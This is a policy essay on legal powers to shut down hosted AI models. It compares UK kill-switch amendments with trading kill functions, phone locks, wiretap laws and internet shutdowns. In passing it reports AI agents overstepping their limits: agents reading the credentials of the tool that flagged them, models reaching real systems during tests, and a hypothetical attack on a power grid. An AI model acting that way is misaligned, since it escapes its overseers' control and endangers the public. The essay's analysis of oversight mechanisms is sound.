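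The enforcement rules were badly drafted. The clause made it an offence to fail to prepare, but did not explicitly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order, though regulations might have done so. Officials could also have received powers to close premises or turn systems off themselves if they reasonably believed that someone had committed an offence or might be about to. Read literally, that would have let them close a data centre because its operator had skipped a drill, even if there was no emergency. The regulations could have ruled this out, but Parliament should not leave that decision to the minister who would hold the power.

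### What changes when the switch is at the building

A data centre operator can cut the electricity and network connection of any model hosted there without the developer's help. This makes a shutdown switch at the data centre useful when the developer is abroad, refuses to cooperate or cannot be found. It also works on any copy of an open-weight model running at the site. SB 1047's duty on computing clusters had a similar advantage, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown.

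Shutting down a whole data centre also stops every copy of a model inside it, including any the developer has forgotten. It therefore does not require a complete list of what to stop, which OpenAI seems to have lacked after the Hugging Face attack.

Shutting down a site near London leaves copies of the model running elsewhere, and the developer's software may send British customers' requests to Ireland or the United States instead. The TechRadar article *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* notes that a company can also keep its software in Frankfurt while relying on a model hosted in another country. Shutting down the Frankfurt site would stop the software but leave the model available to everyone else.

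The operator may also know little about what its tenants run. In many data centres, it supplies the space, power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own machines. The operator can easily find a tenant's equipment, but it cannot tell which of the tenant's programs is dangerous. If the tenant is a cloud company, the same machines may run an AI agent for one customer and appointment software for another, and only the cloud company can separate the two.

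### A shared site with forty tenants

In a hypothetical case, a data centre outside London has 40 tenants. One is an AI company that runs a foreign developer's model for British customers. Others include a hospital group that stores patient records there and a bank that processes payments. AI agents running on the model break into an electricity company's control system, and the minister decides to act. The AI company needs ten days to investigate and fix the fault.

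If the minister orders the shutdown of only the AI system, the operator disconnects the AI company's machines, and that one tenant is offline for ten days. This also affects the tenant's customers, which might include a hospital that uses the model to summarise medical notes, but the patient records and the bank's payments remain available.

If the minister orders the whole site to shut down, all 40 tenants stop. Under Sobel's clause, an operator would have had to follow "post-mortem processes" before the data centre could resume operations, including an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence. If these take the full ten days, the loss is

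40 × 10 = 400 tenant-days,

of which 390 fall on tenants that had nothing to do with the attack. Suppose instead that the operator may reconnect the other 39 after one day, once it has isolated the AI company's machines. The loss is then

39 × 1 + 10 = 49 tenant-days.

Reopening the site in stages avoids almost nine-tenths of the disruption, but the original order can still do harm, because even a day without patient records can be dangerous. A hospital with a working backup at another site might barely notice the shutdown, while one that keeps its backup in the same building would lose access to both copies of its records.

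Both orders keep the AI company offline for the same ten days, so the broader one has no added benefit if the operator can isolate the right machines. The broader order might be justified if the agents had spread to other tenants' machines, or if nobody could tell where they were running. The clause let the minister choose it without trying the narrower one first. The clause also did not require the minister to consider the other tenants, even though large-scale disruption to essential services was one of the harms it was meant to prevent.

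The clause did not define "shutdown" either. Disconnecting the AI company's machines from the network would stop the attack and leave their memory intact for investigators, while cutting the power would erase any unsaved data. The clause did not explicitly protect the weights or logs, although the operator would have needed such records for a useful incident report.

### Challenging an order and ending it

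The clause required written notice, with reasons, as soon as reasonably practicable after officials had used their enforcement powers, such as closing premises. It also provided a right to apply to the High Court over the use of those powers, but did not explicitly extend that right to the minister's original shutdown order. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes stronger protections than the clause offered, including a right to as much notice as possible and a challenge in the High Court.

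An operator could presumably still have sought ordinary judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully. Under the special route, the court could have gone further by changing or cancelling the requirements and ordering compensation. A company that obeyed the minister at once might therefore have had weaker rights than one that resisted until officials came to turn its systems off. Neither route gave the hospital or the bank a stated right to notice or a hearing.

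Within seven days, the minister would have had to lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons for the order, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. An order would therefore have been much harder to hide than one under the AI Kill Switch Act, whose report to Congress has no deadline and need not be public. But the clause did not require MPs to approve the order, and the order would not have lapsed if they disapproved.

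The clause set no limit on how long a shutdown could last. It required the operator to report the incident and prevent a recurrence before restarting, which is more than the AI Kill Switch Act requires. But it did not specify who would approve the repair or how soon they had to decide. In the forty-tenant example, the operator might have to wait for a foreign developer to fix its model before restoring the hospital's records. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because the Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed.

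### The Commons debate

MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June 2026, along with many other proposed changes to the Bill. Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored it, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman and Labour's John McDonnell. Sobel told the Commons that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. He quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Their importance is also a reason to be careful about shutting one down.

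Four days earlier, the US order against Anthropic had cut off Fable 5 in Britain as well. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, cited the loss of access when she asked how the government would protect public services from decisions made abroad. She also cited the competition regulator's estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70 to 80 percent of the public cloud market. A power to shut down British data centres could not have restored access to Fable 5.

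The clause never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day. MPs rejected a proposed strategy on digital sovereignty by 255 to 77, and also rejected a register of foreign powers that threaten British networks. They rejected a proposal on sharing information with countries that do not guarantee fair trials by 246 to 162, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026). The Bill went to the Lords without the shutdown power.

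### Lord Clement-Jones's version

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a revised clause in the Lords by 14 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. He presented it as a safety net (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). It kept most of Sobel's wording but covered more companies (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

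| | Sobel | Clement-Jones |
|---|---|---|
| What the minister could shut down | Data centres, or AI systems they use or deploy | Data centres, or AI systems deployed on a substantial scale |
| Who had to prepare | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| Maximum penalty for failing to prepare | Not stated | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Time limit on a shutdown | None | None |

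An AI provider meant anyone deploying an AI system on a substantial scale, so it could include a foreign developer with many British users. Covering providers was an improvement because a provider can often stop one model without shutting down the rest of the data centre, and can stop copies in several data centres at once. It is unclear whether Britain could enforce an order against a company with no staff or property there. The clause required only the equipment needed for a shutdown, so a provider would not have had to build a way of disabling a single function.

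Clement-Jones also fixed the problem of the criminal group with a private copy, but clumsily. His definition of an emergency included any AI system operating from a data centre, however few people used it, but the narrower of his two orders still applied only to systems deployed on a substantial scale. To stop the private copy, the minister might have had to shut down the entire data centre, unless a court read the power over a site as including power over part of it.

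Some cross-references were also out of date. The paragraph about notice and the High Court referred to powers in subsection (6), but in the new version that subsection contained the prison terms. The Lords could easily have corrected this, but until they did, it was unclear when the special right to go to court applied.

### ControlAI's case, and the objections

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, worked with Sobel on the original amendment. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued in an X post quoted by Computer Weekly that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat within its borders. His examples were cyberattacks run from British data centres and the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

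The first is a good reason for the power, because the machines are within reach of British officials and the developer may be unable or unwilling to help. The second fits the text badly, because a company secretly training a superintelligent model would not have triggered Sobel's clause until an AI system already available to the public or to essential services had contributed to a compromise. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* emphasises that the clause could become the first to define superintelligence in law. But the description appeared only in a duty to report every six months on possible causes of emergencies, and it had no effect on when the minister could act.

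The government objected that switching off access in Britain would do little if the same models remained available or were under development elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Mondaq quotes a blunter version, that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The objection is right about any attempt to rid the world of a dangerous model, and about attacks launched from machines abroad. But it is a poor answer to Miotti's first example, where the attack comes from British machines and stopping them would force the attackers to find new ones.

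Britain also wants companies to build data centres there. Private investment in the sector since July 2024 totals £45 billion, according to Mondaq. Banks and hospitals might hesitate to share a data centre with an AI company if a minister could shut down the whole building because of that company. A requirement to use the narrower order where possible would have done much to reassure them.

In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot objects that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting all of them down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. He prefers to know exactly which systems an agent can reach and to revoke its access to one without affecting anything else. His argument is strong against shutting down whole sites but much weaker against the clause's option to stop a single AI system. His alternative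 also needs preparation that many companies will not have done, and it depends on the company cooperating. A minister might still want a last resort for a company that had lost track of its agents or refused to act.

He adds that no emergency power would have prevented the incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests. That is probably true, because somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can order it stopped.

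Kelly also reports that the chief executive of Civo, a British cloud company, thinks a kill switch solves only half the problem because Britain would still rely on foreign technology. Civo would gain if British customers moved away from American cloud companies, but the June order supports its argument. A government that switches off a foreign model needs a replacement for hospitals and councils to use.

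### What the government chose instead

The government preferred powers to investigate AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

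MPs debated the amended Bill on 24 November. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. Companies would not have to report near misses. Miller runs technology at a company that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but OpenAI's staff did overlook near misses before the July attack.

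Other parts of the Bill could still let a minister stop some uses of AI. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government proposal that would let a minister order an electricity company, for example, to stop using a risky supplier's service, even if the supplier was abroad. Such an order would cut a foreign-hosted model off from the British system it endangered, which shutting down a British data centre might not do.

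The proposal also had more safeguards than either shutdown clause. The minister could issue a direction only if they considered it necessary and proportionate, and would normally have to consult the customer and the supplier and give reasons. The minister could skip the consultation or the reasons on national security grounds, and could order the companies to keep the direction secret.

The Bill as introduced also contained a power to direct organisations to take specific, proportionate measures against cyber threats to national security. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) gives isolating high-risk networks as an example. A minister could perhaps use this power to make a data centre disconnect a single tenant, which is the narrow order from the forty-tenant example. But the specific duty to rehearse a shutdown was in the two rejected clauses,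 so the operator might have to attempt the disconnection for the first time during an emergency.

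## Kill functions required of trading firms and phone makers

The European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to maintain a kill function since January 2018, and California has required phone makers to include one in phones sold there since July 2015. Both laws impose capability duties, since a trading firm must be able to withdraw its orders from the market immediately and a phone must have a function that disables it after a theft. Both also define what the function stops, whereas Sobel's British clause left "shutdown" undefined.

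### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

An order to buy or sell shares stays open until someone accepts it or the firm that placed it cancels it. In algorithmic trading, software decides details such as the timing, price or size of orders and can send thousands before a person notices a problem.

On 1 August 2012 a trading system malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a New Jersey firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, traces the fault to a software update. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but not to the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once activated that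 function. When the market opened, the eighth server began running the old function, which could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough.

From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with an unwanted $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of

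$460 million ÷ 45 = about $10.2 million a minute.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and its technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Senior staff saw a huge position building up, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. In one attempted repair, technicians made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running the old function too.

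Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails naming the defunct function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight paid the $12 million fine without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a market access rule that had required brokers to control such risks since 2011. Knight's own staff had concluded that the firm complied, but they had checked only that its existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A duty to maintain shutdown controls could fail in the same way if companies only have to assess themselves.

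### Cancelling all orders or only some

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a trading firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

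The second requirement makes it practical to cancel "any" orders rather than all of them. Suppose a broker has 10,000 orders open at three exchanges, and one faulty algorithm sent 600 of them. If every order is labeled with the algorithm that sent it, the broker can cancel only those 600. Without labels, it has to cancel all 10,000 or leave the faulty ones open while somebody searches for them.

*Emergency Controls*, a guide from the software company CQG, describes a screen built for this rule. The user can cancel open orders by customer, account, trader, product or algorithm, and can limit the cancellation to purchases or sales. The user must confirm the cancellation before it takes effect.

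The law lets a trading firm combine procedures and switches across separate systems instead of having one physical button, according to *Kill functionality* (2017) by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset, immediately.

The regulation also addresses a problem much like one Anthropic had in June 2026, when it could not see who was using a customer's access key. Some brokers let clients send orders directly to an exchange through the broker's systems, and some of those clients pass the access on to their own clients. The broker must be able to tell these streams of orders apart, though it doesn't need to know who is behind each one. A similar rule for AI services would let a developer block one dangerous user of a shared account. It would not have helped Anthropic sort users by nationality, because the company could have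 told users apart without knowing their citizenship.

### Cancelling orders and stopping the software

Article 12 alone would not have saved Knight, whose orders were turning into trades almost continuously. Cancelling open orders doesn't reverse completed trades or stop the software from sending new orders, so someone also had to stop the router.

Other parts of the regulation require a firm's testing methods to ensure, before it uses an algorithm, that staff can switch the algorithm off where necessary in stressed markets. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. An algorithm that has repeated its strategy a set number of times must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a limit might have stopped Knight's eighth server early in the morning, even if no one yet understood the fault.

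Stopping a trading algorithm suddenly can itself cause harm. If it halts after buying shares but before selling matching ones, the firm is exposed to price changes. Firms must therefore be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and must have another way to manage the positions left open. This is the trading equivalent of the safe state in Article 14 of the AI Act. ESMA notes in its 2026 guidance, in the copy published by the Dutch regulator AFM, that AI-based trading does not currently count as a high-risk use under that Act, so the shutdown requirements for it come mostly from the older trading rules.

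### Who can use it, and who can restart

The trading firm holds the kill function, and its compliance staff must have direct access to it or be in contact at all times with someone who does. An independent risk team must monitor trading alongside the trader in charge, who may be reluctant to stop a profitable algorithm. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test those lines of communication, including outside trading hours.

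Exchanges must provide a backup to a trading firm's own kill function. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, an exchange must be able to cancel a member firm's open orders in three situations: the firm asks because it cannot delete them itself, the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or the exchange or a regulator has started a suspension. SB 1047 would have given computing clusters a comparable backup but did not say when they should use it. Under the trading rules, a regulator's suspension can also lead to cancellation even if the firm does nothing.

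Firms must plan for a timely return to trading, where appropriate, and write a policy on using the kill function. They must review and test these arrangements every year. The annual stress test must show that their controls, including the kill function, can withstand increased trading or market stress. It must include a run with twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months.

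A trading firm's kill function is reversible mainly because it cancels orders before they become trades. A cancelled order is easy to replace, although the new one may get a worse price. Completed trades are much harder to reverse, and Knight had to bear the losses on most of its mistaken trades.

### What supervisors have found

The Irish, British and EU regulators have found better controls than Knight had, but also gaps in the arrangements around them. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Thematic assessment of Algorithmic Trading Firms’ compliance with RTS 6* (2021) praised experienced staff and extensive monitoring. It also found that some firms had no formal plan for what the head of compliance should do after someone activated the kill switch. Firms also gave supervisors too little information to show that they could disable algorithms without disrupting the market.

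Britain kept the EU regulation after Brexit. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Most kept a complete inventory of their algorithms, which a firm needs if it wants to stop only one. Some inventories did not record who was allowed to operate each algorithm, and some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls on orders. The FCA required two of the firms to attest that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

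ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) followed a review of the automatic limits that firms apply before sending orders. Most firms had such limits, but practices varied and were not always robust. The briefing, which is not binding, recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch. It also says that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

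Much of this evidence is about documents and responsibilities. The British review relied heavily on firms' own assessments and does not discuss the kill function by name. Neither it nor the Irish letter gives figures on how often firms had used the function or how quickly it had worked. After several years of mandatory preparation, supervisors report that most firms have the necessary controls, but some still have not decided who does what when a kill switch is used.

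### California's phone law

California's SB 962, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in August 2014, applies to smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state. It exempted some older models that makers could not reasonably adapt. Each phone must have a function that can make its main features unusable to anyone without the owner's authorisation, and must prompt the owner to enable it during setup. The owner can decline or turn it off later, but a thief must not be able to turn it off.

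The function has to survive a factory reset, which would otherwise let a thief wipe the phone and sell it as new. It must also stop anyone but an authorised user from reactivating the phone on a mobile network. An owner who gets the phone back must be able to restore it. A disabled phone can still call 911, because the law doesn't require the function to block emergency calls.

A retailer that knowingly sells a phone without the function faces a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Only public prosecutors can sue.

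The law's weak point is that it requires that an authorised user be able to restore the phone but does not say that only an authorised user may disable it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the bill partly because of this gap, fearing that police or criminals could exploit a mechanism built into every phone. The wireless industry's trade association had also warned that hackers might disable many phones at once.

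To address fears that officials might misuse the phone kill function, the legislature required government agencies to follow section 7908 of California's Public Utilities Code when they request its use to interrupt communications service. That section generally requires a court order.

### The BART shutdown and the court-order rule

That section originated in a dispute over a railway's shutdown of mobile service. On 11 August 2011, the Bay Area Rapid Transit district (BART) expected a protest in its San Francisco stations over a fatal shooting by one of its police officers, so it switched off mobile service in its underground stations downtown for about three hours during the evening rush. BART controlled the equipment that carried the signal underground, so it did not need a court order or a phone company's agreement. The protest did not take place, and passengers who had nothing to do with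 it could not use mobile service, even to call 911.

Brown vetoed a first bill on such shutdowns in 2012 and signed a revised one in 2013. Under Section 7908, state and local bodies, including transit districts, need a judge's order to interrupt service to protect public safety or prevent illegal use. The judge must find probable cause that someone is using or will use the service unlawfully, and that serious and immediate danger will result without an interruption. The order must identify the customers or area affected, interfere with no more communication than necessary, and last only as long as reasonably necessary.

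An agency may interrupt service before getting a court order in an extreme emergency involving immediate danger of death or great bodily injury. It must then normally apply for an order within six hours. BART's shutdown lasted about three hours, so an agency could end a similar shutdown before a judge saw the case. The later application would still create a record and expose a weak justification, but it would not help a passenger who needed to call an ambulance during the shutdown.

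Under the rule, the official usually has to persuade a judge before acting, which reverses the order in the AI Kill Switch Act. But a state law like this does not bind federal agencies, so a similar California law for AI would not have stopped Lutnick's letter.

### Thefts and official use

In the 12 months after Apple added its Activation Lock in September 2013, iPhone thefts fell by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York, and smartphone thefts in London fell by half, according to early figures that officials in the three cities announced in February 2015. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing magazine, estimated from surveys that thieves took 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014.

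These figures suggest that a lock discourages theft, but they do not measure the effect of the California law, which only began to apply in July 2015. They compare one year with the next, so policing or a general fall in street crime may explain part of the change. The officials who announced the city figures had campaigned for kill switches. The law may still have protected people whose phones would otherwise have lacked a lock, and more thieves might give up if they expect nearly every phone to have one.

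There appears to be no publicly documented case of a California agency using the kill function in phones to cut off somebody's service. This slightly eases the fear that a switch in every phone would tempt officials to use it, but it does not show that the court-order rule has stopped them. Police who want to cut off a phone can ask the network operator to disconnect it, under the same rule, and they may more often prefer to keep it working so they can trace it. Governments that have cut communications on a large scale have generally done so through networks, as BART did.

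### Where a hosted model differs

The trading law and the phone law share three useful features. Someone identifiable can use or reverse the kill function, the law defines what the function acts on, and the shutdown can be undone. Both laws also allow a limited shutdown, which stops only one algorithm's orders under the trading law or one stolen phone under the phone law.

An account on a hosted AI model resembles a trading client, and an agent's session resembles a batch of orders, so a developer that labels both can stop a single account or session and leave the rest running. Cancelling a session does not undo actions the agent has completed, such as deleting files, just as cancelling orders does not reverse executed trades.

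A dangerous ability is much harder to isolate. Harmful requests carry no label as reliable as the algorithm's name on a trading order, so the developer has to rely on imperfect filters. A law copied from Article 12 would therefore work well for stopping a user or an agent, but less well for stopping a model from helping with cyberattacks.

The phone law is a closer model for AI than the trading rule in one respect, because it is designed for a lock that somebody will try to defeat. Knight's faulty router did not resist being stopped, but in July OpenAI's agents read the credentials of the tool that had raised the alarm about them. An AI equivalent of a lock that survives a factory reset would be a shutdown that still works after an agent has gained administrator access.

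These shutdowns also affect different people. Knight's errors moved share prices for other traders, but Knight lost $460 million, so it had a strong reason to stop. When a stolen phone is locked, the thief should be the one who loses the use of it. When a developer or an official stops a hosted model, hospitals and businesses that did nothing wrong lose a service they depend on, and they can't restore it themselves, as the owner of a recovered phone can with a password.

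## Wiretap access and internet shutdowns

There is little record of officials using the kill function in phones, but governments have used wiretaps and internet shutdowns for decades. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts 100 countries where people have experienced an internet shutdown since 2016. American law made phone companies build wiretap access into their networks, whereas governments could shut down the internet because a few companies already controlled the connections. Hosted AI models are more like the internet, since their developers can already refuse all requests.

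### A duty to make wiretaps possible

Police with a court order could once tap a phone by attaching equipment to its line. Digital exchanges and mobile phones made this harder, and the FBI asked the U.S. Congress for help. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) became law in October 1994. It requires carriers to be able to isolate a customer's communications and let the government intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications", under a court order or other lawful authorisation.

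CALEA requires carriers to be able to intercept particular calls without handing over everybody's. SB 1047 would not have required similar precision, since a developer that could only take everything offline would have complied. CALEA also bars officials from dictating the design of a carrier's equipment. A carrier employee must take part in activating any interception on the carrier's premises, so officials cannot start one alone.

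The power to order a wiretap comes from laws that already existed when CALEA passed in 1994. For an ordinary criminal investigation, a judge must find probable cause and set a time limit. No comparable American statute specifies when an official may order an AI model stopped, and in June 2026 Lutnick relied on export law instead. If Congress copied only CALEA's requirement that companies be able to carry out orders, it would leave out the kind of laws that do most to limit wiretaps.

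### From telephones to the internet

CALEA originally excluded information services, a category that covered much of what people did online. But the U.S. Congress let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extend the law to a service that replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" if doing so was in the public interest.

In 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA to internet services. The following year, the FCC applied the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with ordinary numbers. Universities and other opponents sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 2006. The duty to provide wiretap access spread from telephone networks to most internet connections without another vote in Congress.

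There was a good reason to extend CALEA, since a suspect could otherwise have avoided a wiretap by making calls over the internet. The extension changed only which companies had to prepare for wiretaps, and a judge still needed the same grounds to authorise one. The draft AI Kill Switch Act provides for covered companies to be redefined every year, but it has no test as specific as CALEA's, which was whether a service replaced telephone service. The Act's scope could therefore grow faster than CALEA's did.

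### Intruders in Greece and the United States

From about August 2004 until March 2005, unknown intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and several of his ministers. The network's equipment came with interception functions meant for the police, but Vodafone had not bought the software that manages and records authorised wiretaps. The intruders installed their own software, which used the dormant functions and hid the evidence. Vodafone discovered the tapping only after text messages failed to arrive and Ericsson, which made the equipment, investigated the fault.

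The American case involved far more companies. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several large carriers. The hackers stole call records and obtained private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about wiretaps and other surveillance that American courts had authorised. China denied involvement.

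The Greek case is better evidence than the American one of the danger of built-in access, because the intruders used the interception functions. In the American case, there is no public proof that the hackers entered through the CALEA systems, and they could have stolen call records without using those systems. But information about court-ordered surveillance is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can reveal which of its agents the FBI is watching.

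An AI shutdown mechanism is less open to unnoticed misuse than wiretap access, because a wiretap works best in secret, while customers would notice a forged shutdown within minutes. A saboteur might still want to cause one, and because a few developers serve many businesses, a single intrusion could do extensive damage.

Narrow shutdown controls also create a target for spies, because they depend on records of who uses each account and what they do with it. If officials have asked a developer to suspend certain accounts, a foreign intelligence service that obtained a list of those requests could learn which of its operations had been discovered. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the requests separate from its ordinary customer records and deleting them when it no longer needs them.

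### How Egypt went offline

BART owned the equipment it switched off, but a government usually needs the help of internet providers to shut down the internet. *Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe, 2018) describes the main methods. A provider can power down its equipment, stop translating web addresses into the numeric addresses that computers use, or change the routing information that guides data to its destination.

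Egypt's main internet providers used routing to cut off access on 28 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Shortly after midnight, they stopped announcing to other networks how to reach theirs, and most of the country's internet became unreachable within about half an hour. Noor, a smaller provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Officials also ordered mobile operators to cut phone service. Vodafone, one of those operators, said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply.

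Internet service returned on 2 February. The shutdown was technically easy to reverse, but the providers could not make up for five days of missed business and emergency messages. Huge crowds protested on 28 January despite the shutdown, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

To stop the most capable hosted models, the US government would need to contact no more companies than Egypt's did to shut down the internet, since most of the leading developers are American. Most other governments could make local providers block a model, but it would keep running in American data centres. Egypt's shutdown therefore shows how quickly a government can act through a few companies under its jurisdiction. It is a poor guide to how American officials would behave, because Mubarak was an autocrat trying to stay in power and American courts can restrain a president.

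### State ownership and African elections

Freyburg and Garbe examined whether internet shutdowns are more likely when the state owns an internet provider. They studied 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016 and found shutdowns around 10 of them. They counted slowed connections and blocked major platforms, such as Facebook or WhatsApp, as shutdowns, along with complete blackouts.

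The study counted a country as having a state-owned provider if the government held a majority of the shares in at least one provider of any size. It also recorded whether the country was an autocracy and whether people other than the government and its agents had committed significant election violence.

All six elections in autocracies with a state-owned provider came with a shutdown, whether or not there was violence. The other four shutdowns happened in countries without a state-owned provider, and all four elections were violent. The researchers conclude that majority ownership by an authoritarian state is associated with shutdowns.

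But their totals also allow a simpler comparison, which leaves out the type of government:

| | Elections with a shutdown | Elections without one | Share with a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| State owned a majority of at least one provider | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| State owned no such majority | 4 | 9 | 31% |

The type of government seems to matter more than state ownership. The 14 elections without a shutdown in the first row all took place in democracies, whose governments had the same means but did not use them. State ownership by itself made no visible difference, though it might make a shutdown easier for a ruler who already wants one.

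Even this is uncertain because there were only ten shutdowns. An autocrat who fears dissent might both keep control of a telephone company and order shutdowns, without one causing the other. The study also did not account for differences in how many people used the internet. Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea were difficult to classify because they restricted the internet so often that it was hard to link a shutdown to an election. The study counted Gabon as a democracy, although other indexes rated it an autocracy. Reclassifying it did not change the main pattern.

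Private ownership did not reliably prevent shutdowns either. In 2016, all three providers in the Republic of Congo were private, and the interior minister still got a shutdown. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies may comply because they want to expand in a country or because their owners are close to its rulers. Providers also often accept a duty to suspend service as a condition of their licence.

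In Uganda that year, the major providers blocked social media on polling day, but Vodafone Uganda's connection kept working. The researchers take this as a sign that a company's owners may affect its willingness to cooperate. The evidence is weak because there is no account of Vodafone Uganda refusing an order, and Vodafone had complied in Egypt five years earlier.

The findings about private companies apply better to AI than those about state ownership. The leading American developers are private, but they need government approval for some exports and may want government contracts. Most are based in the United States, so they cannot treat its government as one foreign customer among many. Private ownership lets a developer refuse an informal request or challenge an order in court, but the developer may do neither.

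### Shutdowns in 2025

In the latest yearly count for Access Now, a digital-rights group that campaigns against shutdowns, Rosson and Anthonio documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Of the 2025 shutdowns, 125 occurred during armed conflicts and 64 during protests or political instability.

Governments also shut down the internet for much less serious reasons. Six countries did so in 2025 to stop students from cheating in exams. Iraq disrupted access 36 times nationwide and another 16 times in its Kurdistan region only. Sudan cut mobile internet across the country during part of its exam period, even though people needed it to find safety in a civil war. Schools can supervise exams without taking a whole country offline, so these shutdowns are strong evidence that officials may use an easy mechanism for convenience as well as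 in emergencies.

The numbers need some care. Access Now includes blocks on individual platforms, and it counts a whole exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's 52 disruptions added only six to the total. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* recorded just 916 events over seven years, while Access Now's figures for the last three years alone add up to

289 + 304 + 313 = 906.

Part of the increase may also reflect better monitoring. Neither count measures how often officials considered a shutdown and decided against it. Access Now recorded shutdowns in 52 countries, only about a quarter of the world's total, although nearly every government could order local providers to cut off service.

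One of the cases was in the United States, where TikTok went offline for 14 hours in January 2025 because of a law that the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. It returned after Donald Trump signalled that he would delay enforcement. The TikTok shutdown resembles an order against a hosted AI model more closely than a national blackout does, because it affected only one company's service. It also shows that legislation and court review do not prevent a broad shutdown, since every American user lost access over a concern about foreign ownership.

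### India's rules and the Kashmir judgment

India is the best place to see whether legal limits restrict officials' use of a mechanism they already have. It accounts for nearly half of the internet shutdowns that the Internet Society recorded between 2019 and 2025, and it has elected governments, detailed rules and an independent supreme court.

Before 2017, Indian magistrates ordered shutdowns under a general power to prevent danger. The suspension rules of 2017 moved the decision to the senior civil servant in charge of national or state home affairs. A lower-ranking official could issue an order when this was unavoidable, but it lapsed unless confirmed within 24 hours. Every order needed written reasons, and a committee of three senior officials had to review it within five working days.

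The main test of those rules came in August 2019, when the national government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off phone and internet services there. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the restrictions. Five months later, the Supreme Court of India (2020) ruled in her case that officials may use only the least restrictive measure available, and that the area and length of a shutdown must match what the emergency requires.

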